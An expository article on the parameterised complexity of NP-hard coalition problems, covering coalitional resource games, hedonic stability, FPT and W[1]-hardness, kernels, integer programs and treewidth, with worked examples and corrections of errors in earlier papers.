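# Parameterised complexity and the tractable cases of NP-hard coalition problems

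## Why a hardness proof is where the search begins

A coalition is a set of agents that act together, such as firms that share a contract or parties that form a government. Economists and political scientists study which coalitions form and how the members share what they gain. Computer scientists ask how long it takes to work out what the agents can achieve, or how they should group themselves, when everyone's resources and wishes are fully known. For many natural versions of the problem, every known general method takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. Parameterised complexity is the part of algorithm theory that traces this slowness to particular features of the input, and so identifies the cases that a computer can solve exactly and fast.

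Most of the problems are versions of three questions. The simplest to state is whether a given coalition can succeed. For example, in a coalitional resource game (CRG), agents pool resources to achieve goals, and a coalition succeeds if it has enough resources to achieve a set of goals that includes at least one from each member's list.

A planner with authority over all the agents will instead look for the best way to divide them into disjoint coalitions. Such a division is called a coalition structure, and if each coalition has a value, the best structure is the one with the highest total. Ten agents can form 115,975 structures, and twenty can form about 52 trillion.

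When agents can leave their groups, we need to ask whether any of them would. A division is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone. It is Nash-stable if, in addition, no agent would rather move to another existing group. Games in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own group are called hedonic games.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Checking an answer to such a question is often easy. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calculates how many steps it takes to check Nash stability in a model where d numbers describe each agent's abilities. Each of n agents has at most about n groups to consider, and valuing a group takes about d steps, so the check takes roughly n²d steps, or about three million for a thousand agents with three abilities each. Finding a stable division, however, is NP-hard for hedonic games in general.

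P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of an employee at Meta whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Such a group is called a clique. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, because researchers have found quick translations, called reductions, from each to the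 others. A hardness proof for a coalition problem is another reduction. For example, it may turn any Boolean formula into a game in which the group succeeds exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true.

A hardness proof shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no single method solves every instance of the problem exactly in polynomial time. The instances in some application may still all be easy, a nearly best answer may be quick to find, and exponential time is acceptable with twelve agents. Fortnow similarly allows that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers for Boolean formulas work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

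### An input with several parts

Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability* treats a proof of NP-completeness as the start of work on a problem, with the next step being to find out which restrictions make the problem easy. One of its examples is Partition, which in coalition terms means splitting n agents into two teams of equal total strength. Partition is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm solves it by going through the agents one at a time and recording in a table which totals a team could have reached so far. With a thousand agents whose strengths are whole numbers up to 100, half the total is at most 50,000, so the table has at most 50 million entries. The hard instances need strengths with very many digits, so they never arise when all strengths are between 1 and 100.

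Shrot, Aumann and Kraus (2009), in *Easy and hard coalition resource game formation problems*, applied this reasoning to coalitions. They objected that earlier hardness results "consider the entire input as one". The description of a coalition resource game (CRG) includes agents, goals, resources and tables of who owns and who needs what. A reduction from Boolean formulas can let all of these grow together, but in an application one part often stays small. A relief operation, for example, may have a thousand volunteers but only ten goals. If the problem is hard because of the number of goals, having a thousand volunteers does not make it intractable.

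The argument assumes that the parameter is small in practice. No theorem can establish this, so somebody has to measure the parameter in the application. An algorithm that is fast only when there are few goals does not help an organisation with two hundred.

### Other answers to hardness

Older responses to a hardness proof are better for many purposes. One is an approximation algorithm, which comes with a proof that its answer lies within a stated factor of the best. This suits a planner who wants a good division, since a division worth 95 per cent of the best is nearly as useful. It suits yes-or-no questions less well, because a coalition that can pay only 95 per cent of the cost of its goals has not succeeded. Sometimes the question can be relaxed, for example by asking for a division that nobody would gain much by leaving. For some problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

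Heuristics give up proven guarantees and rely on experience. A natural heuristic for finding a stable division is to let agents move one at a time, each to a group it prefers, until none wants to move. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* proves that this procedure stops within an explicitly bounded number of rounds, but only under two added assumptions about the agents' abilities and incentives. Without assumptions of this kind, the moves can cycle forever. If a heuristic finds a stable division, the missing guarantee doesn't matter, because the division is easy to check. If it fails, the user can't tell whether no stable division exists or the search missed it.

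Exact search that can stop early is perhaps the strongest alternative to exploiting a small parameter. The program keeps the best division found so far, discards groups of divisions that cannot beat it, and reports a bound on how far that division might be from the best. Sandholm and colleagues showed in 1999 that, if no coalition has a negative value, searching only the divisions with one or two coalitions gives a total within a factor of n of the best. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such divisions, and every possible coalition appears in one of them, so the search finds the most valuable coalition, and no division can be worth more than n times that. For twenty agents, this first stage examines 524,288 divisions. For a thousand agents it is infeasible, and a small parameter, if there is one, becomes useful.

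### Measuring time with two numbers

A parameter is a number measured on the input, such as the number of goals, that is expected to be small. Write n for the size of the input and k for the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. A problem is in XP if it is solvable in polynomial time for each fixed k, with an exponent that may grow with k. XP algorithms are far slower than FPT ones on sizeable inputs, although *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026), a study of divisions that nobody would leave to be alone, calls them slightly worse.

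With n = 1000 and k = 10, an algorithm that needs 2ᵏ times n steps takes about a million steps, or a millisecond at a billion steps a second. An algorithm that needs nᵏ steps takes 10³⁰, or some thirty trillion years. Checking each distinct group of ten among a thousand people only once reduces this to about 2.6 × 10²³ steps, which would still take eight million years. The first algorithm also slows down as k grows, taking about 13 days with k = 40 and about 36 years with k = 50.

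Chan, Chitnis and Sarpatwar (2010), in *Parameterized View of Coalition Resource Games*, use the problem Vertex Cover to show where a factor like 2ᵏ comes from. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that together touch every edge. If the vertices are guests at a party and the edges join guests who quarrel, the problem is whether the organiser can end every quarrel by sending home at most k guests. The organiser picks any quarrelling pair. At least one of the two must go, so the organiser tries both options, with at most k − 1 more guests to send home in each. After k rounds there are at most 2ᵏ cases to check, however many guests there are.

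The same problem can also be shrunk before it is solved. A kernel is an equivalent instance that a polynomial-time procedure can produce from the original and whose size depends only on k. Anyone with more than k quarrels must be sent home, because otherwise all of that person's opponents, more than k people, would have to be. (Chan and colleagues state the rule for k quarrels or more, which is slightly too strong, since someone with exactly k opponents could stay if all k opponents were sent home.) Simple rules also remove people with two quarrels or fewer, so everyone left has between three and k quarrels. The k people to be sent home take part in at most k² quarrels, and everybody else must have at least three of those, so at most k²/3 + k people remain if the answer is yes. For k = 10 that is 43 people, however many there were at first, and any method, including the rivals above, can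 then be used on the smaller instance.

A decidable problem is FPT exactly when it has a kernel. A kernel gives an FPT algorithm because brute force on the kernel takes time that depends only on k. Conversely, suppose an algorithm runs in time f(k) · nᶜ. If n is at most f(k), the input is already small enough to count as a kernel. If n is larger, the algorithm finishes within nᶜ⁺¹ steps, which is polynomial, so one can solve the problem and output a trivial yes or no instance.

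### Problems that resist a small parameter

Instead of sending k people home, the organiser could look for k people with no quarrels among them. Such a set is called an independent set, and it exists exactly when sending the other n − k people home would end every quarrel. For classical complexity, the two problems are nearly the same. The translation between them is quick and correct, but it replaces the small parameter k with the much larger n − k. The branching method now takes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ cases, which is 2⁹⁹⁰ for n = 1000 and k = 10.

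Parameterised complexity therefore needs a stricter kind of reduction. A parameterised reduction must preserve the answer, run in FPT time, and produce an instance whose new parameter is bounded by a function of the old parameter alone. An easy example reduces Independent Set to Clique by removing every edge and joining every pair of vertices that was not joined before. An independent set of k vertices becomes a clique of k vertices, so the parameter remains k.

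W[1] is the class of problems that have a parameter-preserving reduction to finding a clique of size k. A problem is W[1]-hard if the clique problem has such a reduction to it, which makes it at least as hard as finding a clique of size k. Researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is FPT. A W[1]-hard problem may still be in XP, as Clique is, in which case it can be solved in practice for k = 2 or 3 but rarely for much larger k.

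Para-NP-hardness is a worse result, meaning that the problem is already NP-hard for some fixed value of the parameter. For example, deciding whether the organiser can spread the guests over k rooms with no quarrelling pair in the same room is graph colouring, which is NP-hard with three rooms. Unless P = NP, this rules out even a algorithm whose running time is polynomial for each fixed k with an exponent that grows with k, because it would solve the three-room case in polynomial time.

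### The conjectures at the end of 2026

All these hardness results rest on unproved conjectures, including P ≠ NP. Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, thinks a proof is not far off, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). The optimism came from a result described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but nobody has yet gone from it to a proof of P ≠ NP.

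The conjecture behind W[1]-hardness is FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses it in the form that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time F(k) · nᶜ, for any computable F and any constant c. Like P ≠ NP, the conjecture is unproved. A proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP, because Clique would be solvable in polynomial time if P were equal to NP. The conjecture could be refuted before P versus NP is settled, since no one knows how to derive P = NP from FPT = W[1].

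The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, has been refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula made of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Trying all assignments to n variables takes 2ⁿ rounds, and ETH held that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm runs in time 2ᶜⁿ. For a quarter of a century researchers used it to show that particular FPT and XP algorithms were close to the best possible. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic released another in the same month. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and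 Rafael Pass have since found an elementary refutation of 18 pages.

For coalition problems the damage is limited. ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so that conjecture has lost one of its supports, but nobody has shown that ETH's failure makes it false. The numbers above show why. Ten true-or-false variables are enough to name one of a thousand people, so a hundred can describe a choice of ten, and their 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings come to about the same 10³⁰ as before. A faster method for 3-SAT does not directly reduce this number, because 3-SAT allows only three literals per clause, and a clause forbidding a pair who are not friends needs twenty to spell out both names. Splitting such clauses into pieces of three requires new variables for every forbidden pair, so any saving applies to a vastly longer list of variables.

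Results that rely on ETH for a precise running time need rereading. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ for any constant ε > 0, and the new algorithms do not contradict that. Most of the old bounds still hold under SH, with a slightly smaller exponent. For Vertex Cover, for example, ETH excluded a factor of 2ᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾, while SH excludes a factor of 2 to the power k¹⁻ᵋ. The SH bounds lose differences of a logarithmic factor in the exponent, though Molter recovers several of them from FPT ≠ W[1] alone.

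The new algorithms solve Vertex Cover and Independent Set in time subexponential in the number of vertices, but they are not known to work for some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes an obstacle when the solution must be connected, a common requirement for coalitions in a network. The natural way to write connectedness as a formula takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new bound is no better than 2ⁿ.

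None of this makes hard coalition problems easier to solve today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the stated running time goes beyond exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, compared with around 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

### Integer programs with few unknowns

Many FPT algorithms for coalition problems reduce the problem to a small integer linear program (ILP) and then apply a general theorem about ILPs. An ILP is a set of linear constraints on unknowns that must take whole-number values. For example, dividing 75 agents into x teams of six and y teams of ten requires 6x + 10y = 75, where neither x nor y is negative. This equation has fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, because 6x + 10y is even whenever x and y are whole numbers. Deciding whether an ILP has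 a solution is NP-hard in general, since unknowns restricted to 0 and 1 can represent the variables of a Boolean formula.

Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that ILP feasibility is FPT in the number of unknowns p. His algorithm takes f(p) times a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write the program, so it can handle many constraints and large coefficients. The real-number solutions fill a convex region in p dimensions. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain a whole-number point. Otherwise, it is thin in some direction, and all its whole-number points lie on a few parallel slices, the number of which depends only on p. Each slice is a problem with one dimension fewer, so the algorithm repeats on every slice, at most p levels deep.

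The example with teams has two unknowns whether there are 75 agents or 75 million. The theorem also applies when agents fall into a few types and those within a type are interchangeable, since a coalition is then just a count for each type. However, the function f grows quickly. In Ravi Kannan's improved version of 1987, it is p to a power proportional to p, which is practical for five unknowns but not for a hundred.

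### Sparse graphs and additive preferences

When the input includes a network of who knows, likes or can work with whom, the useful parameters measure its shape. The vertex cover number is the smallest number of vertices that together touch every edge. A manager and 999 subordinates who deal only with the manager form a star, which has vertex cover number 1. A chain of a thousand agents, each linked to the next, has vertex cover number 500.

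Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree decomposition places the vertices in overlapping bags and joins the bags into a tree, so that every edge has both ends in some bag and the bags containing any one vertex form a connected piece of the tree. Its width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any tree decomposition. The chain a–b–c–d fits into the bags {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, so its treewidth is 1, like that of every tree with at least one edge. Linking d to a turns the chain into a ring, which needs bags of three, such as {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}, and so has treewidth 2. If every agent is linked to every other, one bag has to hold all n agents and the treewidth is n − 1. Small bags help because an algorithm can work through the tree bag by bag, storing only how the finished part can combine with the few agents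 in the current bag.

A graph with vertex cover number k has treewidth at most k, because a tree decomposition can use one bag for each remaining vertex, containing that vertex and the whole cover. So an FPT algorithm for small treewidth also works for small vertex cover number, and a hardness proof for small vertex cover number also applies to small treewidth. Small treewidth does not imply a small vertex cover number, since a chain of a thousand vertices has treewidth 1 but vertex cover number 500. Treedepth, a measure of how shallow a graph is, lies between the two.

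Preferences also need a compact description. In a game with n agents, each agent belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups, too many to list a value for each when n is large. With additively separable preferences, an agent's value for a group is the sum of its values for the other members, and being alone is worth 0. If Ann values Ben at 3 and Carl at −1, she values the group of all three at 2. She would rather be alone than with only Carl, but she will accept him if Ben is there too. A thousand agents then need at most 999,000 numbers, and fewer if most pairs are indifferent to each other. Drawing an arrow for every nonzero value produces a graph, whose treewidth or vertex cover number can serve as the parameter. Additively separable preferences cannot express every case, such as Ann liking Ben and Carl together but neither of them separately.

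## Pooling resources when there are few goals

In *On the Representation and Complexity of Cooperative Games*, Wooldridge and Dunne present the coalitional resource game (CRG), which they introduced in 2006, as one explanation of where a coalition's options come from. In their earlier model, the qualitative coalitional game, the modeller specifies which sets of goals each coalition can achieve. In a CRG, these sets follow from the resources the members own and the resources each goal requires.

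A CRG has a finite set of agents, a finite set G of goals and a finite set R of resources. Each agent i has a list Gᵢ of goals, any one of which would satisfy it. The endowment en(i, r) is the amount of resource r that agent i owns, and the requirement req(g, r) is the amount of r that achieving goal g uses up. All these amounts are non-negative integers.

The members of a coalition C pool what they own, so en(C, r) is the sum of en(i, r) over the members. Similarly, req(G′, r) is the sum of req(g, r) over the goals in a set G′. The set G′ satisfies C if it includes at least one goal from every member's list, and it is feasible for C if req(G′, r) ≤ en(C, r) for every resource r. The coalition is successful if some non-empty set of goals satisfies it and is feasible for it, and succ(C) is the collection of all such sets.

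For example, take two kinds of resource and three agents, a, b and c, who each own one unit of both, written (1, 1). Goal g1 requires (2, 1), g2 requires (1, 2) and g3 requires (3, 0). Agent a wants g1 or g2, b wants g2 or g3, and c wants g1 or g3. Together the three agents own (3, 3), exactly enough for g1 and g2, which satisfy everyone. Agents a and b together own (2, 2), enough for g2, which they both want. Agents b and c also own (2, 2), but they can't both be satisfied. The only goal they both want is g3, which requires three units of the first resource, and any pair of goals requires at least three.

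Goals in this model are shared, so the coalition spends resources on g2 only once, and it counts for every member who wants it. An agent with two goals on its list is satisfied by either one and gains nothing more from getting both.

Adding an agent can help or hurt a coalition. Agents b and c fail until a joins them. But suppose a fourth agent, d, owns nothing and wants only g3. If d joins a and b, the coalition still has (2, 2) and must now supply the resources for g3, so it fails.

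Wooldridge and Dunne also show that any CRG can be translated into an equivalent qualitative game whose description is at most the square of the original length. The reverse translation is sometimes impossible. In a CRG, a coalition with enough resources for two goals has enough for either one alone, whereas in a qualitative game a coalition may be able to achieve both goals together but neither alone. Even where a translation exists, the smallest equivalent CRG can be exponentially larger.

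### Four questions about success

Shrot, Aumann and Kraus studied four problems in this model:

- Successful coalition: given a coalition C, is it successful?
- Successful coalition of size k: is there a successful coalition with exactly k members?
- Maximal coalition: does every coalition that contains C and at least one more agent fail?
- Maximal successful coalition: is C successful, and does every larger coalition containing it fail?

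A maximal coalition need not be successful. With the fourth agent d in the game, {a, b, c} is a maximal successful coalition, because all four agents together have (3, 3), which is not enough to achieve both g3 and a goal for a. The coalition {a, b, d} fails but is also maximal, because the only way to enlarge it is to add c, and the resulting coalition fails too.

The successful coalition problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a proposed set of goals can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because we can reduce satisfiability to it, starting from a Boolean formula made of clauses. Each variable x gets two goals, "x is true" and "x is false", and one resource, of which either goal needs one unit. Each clause gets an agent whose list contains the goals that would make the clause true. One agent owns a single unit of every resource, and the others own nothing. The coalition of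 all the agents therefore has enough resources for at most one of the two goals for each variable, so it succeeds exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

Finding a successful coalition of size k is also NP-complete. The maximal coalition problem is co-NP-complete, where co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers can be verified quickly given suitable evidence. A larger coalition, together with a set of goals with which it succeeds, is such evidence that C is not maximal. The maximal successful coalition problem combines an NP question with a co-NP question, so it is in the class Dᵖ. It is at least NP-hard, because no coalition is larger than the one containing all the agents, and for that coalition the problem reduces to whether it is successful.

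### Trying every set of goals

The formula construction needs two goals for each variable, so a formula with a hundred variables becomes a game with two hundred goals. With only ten goals, an algorithm can answer the first question by trying every non-empty set of goals and checking whether it satisfies each member of C and whether C has enough resources to achieve it. If m is the number of goals, there are 2ᵐ − 1 sets to try, and each check takes polynomial time, so the problem is FPT in the number of goals.

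Suppose the relief operation with a thousand volunteers and ten goals has twenty kinds of supplies. After adding up the volunteers' supplies once, the program has 1,023 sets of goals to try. Each set takes about 10,000 steps to compare with the thousand lists and another 200 to add up the supplies its goals require. That makes about ten million steps in total, which take a hundredth of a second at a billion steps a second. Doubling the number of volunteers would roughly double the time. Adding goals increases the time much faster, so thirty goals would take about nine hours and forty about seventeen months.

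The number of goals depends on whether people want the same things. Hundreds of volunteers can share a single goal, such as reopening a hospital or clearing a road. If each volunteer instead wants their own travel costs repaid, there are hundreds of goals, and trying every set of them is infeasible.

The maximal coalition problem can be solved by checking one coalition for each set of goals. It looks harder because there may be far too many larger coalitions containing C to check individually. If 980 agents are outside C, for example, there are 2⁹⁸⁰ − 1 such coalitions. For each set of goals G′, the algorithm collects every agent whom G′ satisfies. If this group contains C and at least one other agent, and has enough resources to achieve G′, then C is not maximal. If no set of goals passes this test, C is maximal.

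The test misses no cases, because adding satisfied agents never reduces the pooled resources. Suppose some larger coalition D succeeds with G′. Everyone in D belongs to the group of agents whom G′ satisfies. The rest of the group require no further goals, and their endowments cannot be negative. So if D has enough resources to achieve G′, the whole group does too.

The same method can determine whether a successful coalition with at least k members exists. For each set of goals, the algorithm collects every agent the set satisfies, then checks whether there are at least k of them and whether they have enough resources between them to achieve the goals. Testing whether C is a maximal successful coalition also requires checking that C itself succeeds. All of these algorithms try at most 2ᵐ sets of goals.

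### Why exactly k is different

Shrot and colleagues claimed the same result for coalitions of exactly k members. Their algorithm collects all the agents whom G′ satisfies. If there are not exactly k of them, it moves on to the next set of goals. Otherwise, it checks whether their pooled resources are enough to achieve G′. If no set of goals passes, the algorithm returns no.

Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat (2011), in *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games*, found a counterexample to the algorithm. Suppose there are more than k agents, every goal is free, and any goal satisfies every agent. Every coalition of size k is then successful. But every non-empty set of goals satisfies more than k agents, so the algorithm rejects every set and wrongly returns no. The error occurs even with two agents, one free goal and k = 1.

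When this algorithm answers yes, it is still correct, because it has found k agents whose pooled resources cover a set of goals that satisfies them all. It goes wrong by overlooking smaller coalitions within the satisfied group. One possible repair is to consider every group of at least k satisfied agents and choose k members from it. This works with one kind of resource, because the k agents who own the most of it are always the best choice. With several kinds, there may be no single best choice, since one agent may own most of the fuel and another most of the lorries.

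Chitnis and colleagues proved that no repair can work in general unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single goal. They start from Independent Set. The construction has four steps:

1. Create one agent for each vertex and one kind of resource for each edge.
2. Create a single goal, which every agent wants.
3. Give an agent no units of an edge's resource if its vertex is an end of that edge, and one unit otherwise.
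4. Let the goal require k − 1 units of every resource.

Now take any k agents and any edge. Together, the agents own k units of the edge's resource if neither end is among their vertices, k − 1 if one end is, and k − 2 if both are. Only k − 2 is too few, so the agents succeed exactly when no edge joins two of their vertices, meaning that the vertices form an independent set.

A chain of four vertices p–q–s–t shows this with k = 2. There are three edges, so the goal requires (1, 1, 1). Agent p owns (0, 1, 1), q owns (0, 0, 1), s owns (1, 0, 0) and t owns (1, 1, 0). Agents p and s together have (1, 1, 1) and succeed. Agents p and q together have (0, 1, 2) and fail, because neither owns any of the first resource, which corresponds to the edge between them.

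The problem is thus para-NP-hard in the number of goals. With a single goal, trying every set of goals is trivial, and all the difficulty is in choosing the members. Trying every group of k agents as well is practical only for very small k.

The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to find a successful coalition with at most k members, even when there are few goals. Everyone in that game wants the goal, so a successful coalition with fewer than k members can add agents until it has exactly k. This matters to an organiser who wants to know the smallest team that can do a job, which is a more common question than whether a team of an exact size can do it. Finding a successful coalition with at least k members is easy when there are few goals.

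The correction is easy to miss. Chitnis and colleagues give the right result in their theorem and table, but their conclusion repeats the error that their counterexample exposes, describing all the problems as FPT in the number of goals.

### Questions about the use of resources

A coalition may have several ways to succeed, and some may use less of a scarce resource than others. Wooldridge and Dunne defined six problems of this kind, and Chitnis and colleagues applied parameterised complexity to them. In the table, G₀ is a given set of goals and b(r) is a given limit on the use of resource r.

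| Problem | The answer is yes if | Classical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary resource | every set in succ(C) uses some of resource r | co-NP-complete |
| Strictly necessary resource | C is successful and every set in succ(C) uses some of r | Dᵖ-complete |
| Least use of a resource | no set in succ(C) uses less of r than the successful set G₀ | co-NP-complete |
| Pareto-efficient goal set | no set in succ(C) uses less than G₀ of one resource and no more of any other | co-NP-complete |
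| Resource bounds | some set in succ(C) uses at most b(r) of every resource r | NP-complete |
| Conflicting coalitions | every set in succ(C₁) and every set in succ(C₂) respect the bounds separately but not together | co-NP-complete |

A program can solve all six problems by trying every set of goals, listing all those in succ(C) with their costs, and reading the answer from the list. For example, if agents a, b and c each have two units of both resources instead of one, together they own (6, 6). No single goal satisfies all three agents, but any two goals do. The list then has four entries: {g1, g2} at a cost of (3, 3), {g2, g3} at (4, 2), {g1, g3} at (5, 1), and all three goals at (6, 3).

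Every entry in the list uses some of both resources, so both are necessary, and because the list isn't empty, both are also strictly necessary. The two notions differ when a coalition fails. For example, b and c cannot succeed with their original endowments, so every resource is necessary for them but none is strictly necessary. An organiser deciding which supplies to protect would normally want the strict version.

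If the priority is to save the second resource, the best entry is {g1, g3}, which uses only one unit of it. The least-use problem is to decide whether a given set already uses as little as possible, and {g1, g2} does not. Each of the three pairs is Pareto-efficient, because switching to another pair saves one resource only by using more of the other. Achieving all three goals is not efficient, since {g1, g2} uses less of the first resource and the same amount of the second. The definition doesn't require G₀ to be successful. The set {g3} achieves none of agent a's goals, but it counts as efficient because it uses none of the second resource and every successful set uses some.

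Limits of (4, 2) leave only {g2, g3}, while limits of (2, 6) leave nothing. Such limits might come from storage space or a regulator, and can be tighter than what the coalition owns.

The problem of conflicting coalitions requires two lists, one for each coalition. With the original endowments of (1, 1), a and b can succeed together only with g2, and a and c only with g1. Under limits of (2, 2), either goal can be achieved separately, but both together require (3, 3), so the coalitions conflict. The program compares every entry in one list with every entry in the other, which takes at most 4ᵐ comparisons for m goals, or about a million for ten goals.

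This definition of conflict is rather strict. It requires every successful set of goals to respect the limits on its own, so a single set that exceeds them changes the answer to no, even if all the sets within the limits clash. Someone who only cares about the sets within the limits can delete the others from both lists before comparing them. The algorithm then solves a slightly different problem but takes no longer.

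Wooldridge and Dunne list the least-use problem as NP-complete, but Chitnis and colleagues list it as co-NP-complete. For the question as stated in the table, only co-NP-complete can be right unless NP = co-NP. A yes is a claim about all successful sets, so a single successful set that uses less of the resource proves that the answer is no.

To prove hardness, Chitnis and colleagues add a goal that requires only a new resource that no other goal uses. If this goal is on every member's list and the coalition owns just enough of the new resource to achieve it, the coalition can always succeed by choosing it. The coalition can succeed without the new resource exactly when it could already succeed in the original game. Deciding whether the new goal uses the least possible amount of the new resource is therefore as hard as deciding whether the original coalition fails.

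A similar proof for resource bounds contains a mistake. It adds a resource with a limit of |C| − 1 units, where |C| is the number of members, but every goal needs |C| units of it. The answer in the new game is therefore always no, whether or not the original coalition succeeds, so the construction does not prove hardness. Setting every limit to the amount the coalition owns gives a simpler proof. These limits exclude nothing, so the question becomes whether the coalition is successful, which is hard even for small coalitions or few kinds of resource. The mistake does not affect the algorithm that tries every set of goals.

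### Tasks that agents can partly complete

In a CRG, a coalition either achieves a goal or does not. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) replaces goals with tasks that agents can complete to different degrees. Each task is a function that maps the amounts of resources assigned to it to a number, its level of completion. Resources can come in whole units, like lorries, or in any quantity, like electricity. Each agent's utility is its value for the levels of all the tasks minus its cost for the resources it contributes. A CRG goal is the special case of a task whose level is 1 if it receives everything it requires and 0 otherwise.

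In their example, three power plants can produce 40, 60 and 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A company pays for at most 100 GWh at once, and to encourage joint sales it pays every plant in a coalition the full price of the coalition's combined energy. A plant's cost per unit contributed equals the company's price per unit. If the plants contribute 40, 50 and 50, they reach the cap, and their utilities are 60, 50 and 50. If the largest plant contributes 100 and the others nothing, its utility is 0 and theirs are 100 each.

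A coalition in this model is a set of agents and the contribution each commits to make. Its members can't rely on anyone outside, so Newman and colleagues measure each member's utility assuming outsiders do the worst they could. A coalition blocks a coalition structure if all its members would be strictly better off by this measure, and the pessimistic core is the set of structures that no coalition blocks. If all three power plants form one coalition, the structure is in the core exactly when they contribute 100 GWh in total. If they contributed only 70, for example, each plant with spare capacity could add 10 and be paid for 30 more. The structure where only the largest plant contributes is also in the core, because that plant would earn nothing on its own and the other two have no reason to join it in a new arrangement.

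Combining groups is safe, as it is with maximal coalitions in a CRG. If two coalitions merge and everyone keeps their commitments, no member's worst case gets worse, because there are fewer outsiders whose behaviour is uncertain. So if the core contains any structure, it contains one with all the agents in a single coalition. Newman and colleagues also show that agents whose choices never affect one another can be placed in separate coalitions, and the resulting structure will still be in the core.

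The model can represent every transferable-utility game, in which each coalition has a value that its members can divide as they like. Translating a game into the model preserves the core but requires a separate task for every possible coalition, or over a million tasks for twenty agents. The translation is efficient only relative to the size of a description that lists a value for every coalition in the original game.

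This generality makes the problems harder. Newman and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible contributions and that all the functions can be computed in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given structure is in the pessimistic core is then complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and co-NP that covers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?" Here, the question is whether, for every coalition that might leave, outsiders have a response that makes leaving unattractive to at least one member.

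The hardness proof uses a Boolean formula and divides its variables between two agents. One agent wants the formula to be true and the other wants it to be false. An agent makes a variable true by assigning a resource to the corresponding task. At the start, no agent assigns any resources, and the formula is false. The agent who wants it to be true can gain by leaving if and only if it can set its own variables so that the formula is true whatever the other agent does.

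Deciding whether the core is non-empty is Π₂ᵖ-hard and in Σ₃ᵖ, one level higher, but its exact complexity is open. The corresponding problem for CRGs is NP-hard and in Σ₃ᵖ, and its exact complexity is also open. Outsiders complicate the problem less in a CRG, because the worst they can do is contribute nothing. *Solving coalitional resource games* (Dunne, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) introduced notions of stability for CRGs under which checking a given coalition structure takes time exponential only in the number of goals.

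Newman and colleagues leave the parameterised complexity of their model to future work, but a small change to their proof rules out an equally simple tractability result for few tasks. The change replaces all the tasks with a single one, whose level is 1 if the resources assigned to it make the formula true and 0 otherwise. One agent values a level of 1 and the other a level of 0, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Core membership is therefore Π₂ᵖ-hard even with one task and two agents. Limiting the number of goals gives tractable cases for CRGs because each goal has only two states and a fixed list of resource requirements, whereas one task can encode an entire formula. A tractable case of the new model would have to restrict the task functions as well as the number of tasks.

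## Small coalitions and few kinds of resource

An organisation with two hundred goals can't try every set of them, but it may depend on a single scarce resource, such as money or machine time, and many coalitions have only a few members. Neither restriction makes the successful coalition problem fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), although an exact answer is still feasible for coalitions of two or three members.

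### One kind of resource

Suppose lorries are the only resource and every goal needs one lorry. A coalition can then achieve a given set of goals if it has at least as many lorries as there are goals, which is easy to check. The hard part is choosing a few goals that together satisfy every member.

This is the NP-hard problem Hitting Set in another form. Given a collection of sets and a number k, Hitting Set asks whether some group of at most k elements includes at least one element of every set. The reduction to a coalitional resource game (CRG) has four steps:

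1. Create one agent for each set and one goal for each element.
2. Let each agent's list consist of the goals for the elements of its set.
3. Create a single resource, and let every goal require one unit of it.
4. Give k units to one agent and none to the others.

Together, the agents have enough resources for any k goals but no more, so they succeed exactly when k elements are enough to hit every set. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} become three agents. They fail with k = 1, because every goal leaves one agent unsatisfied, but succeed with k = 2, because any two goals satisfy all three.

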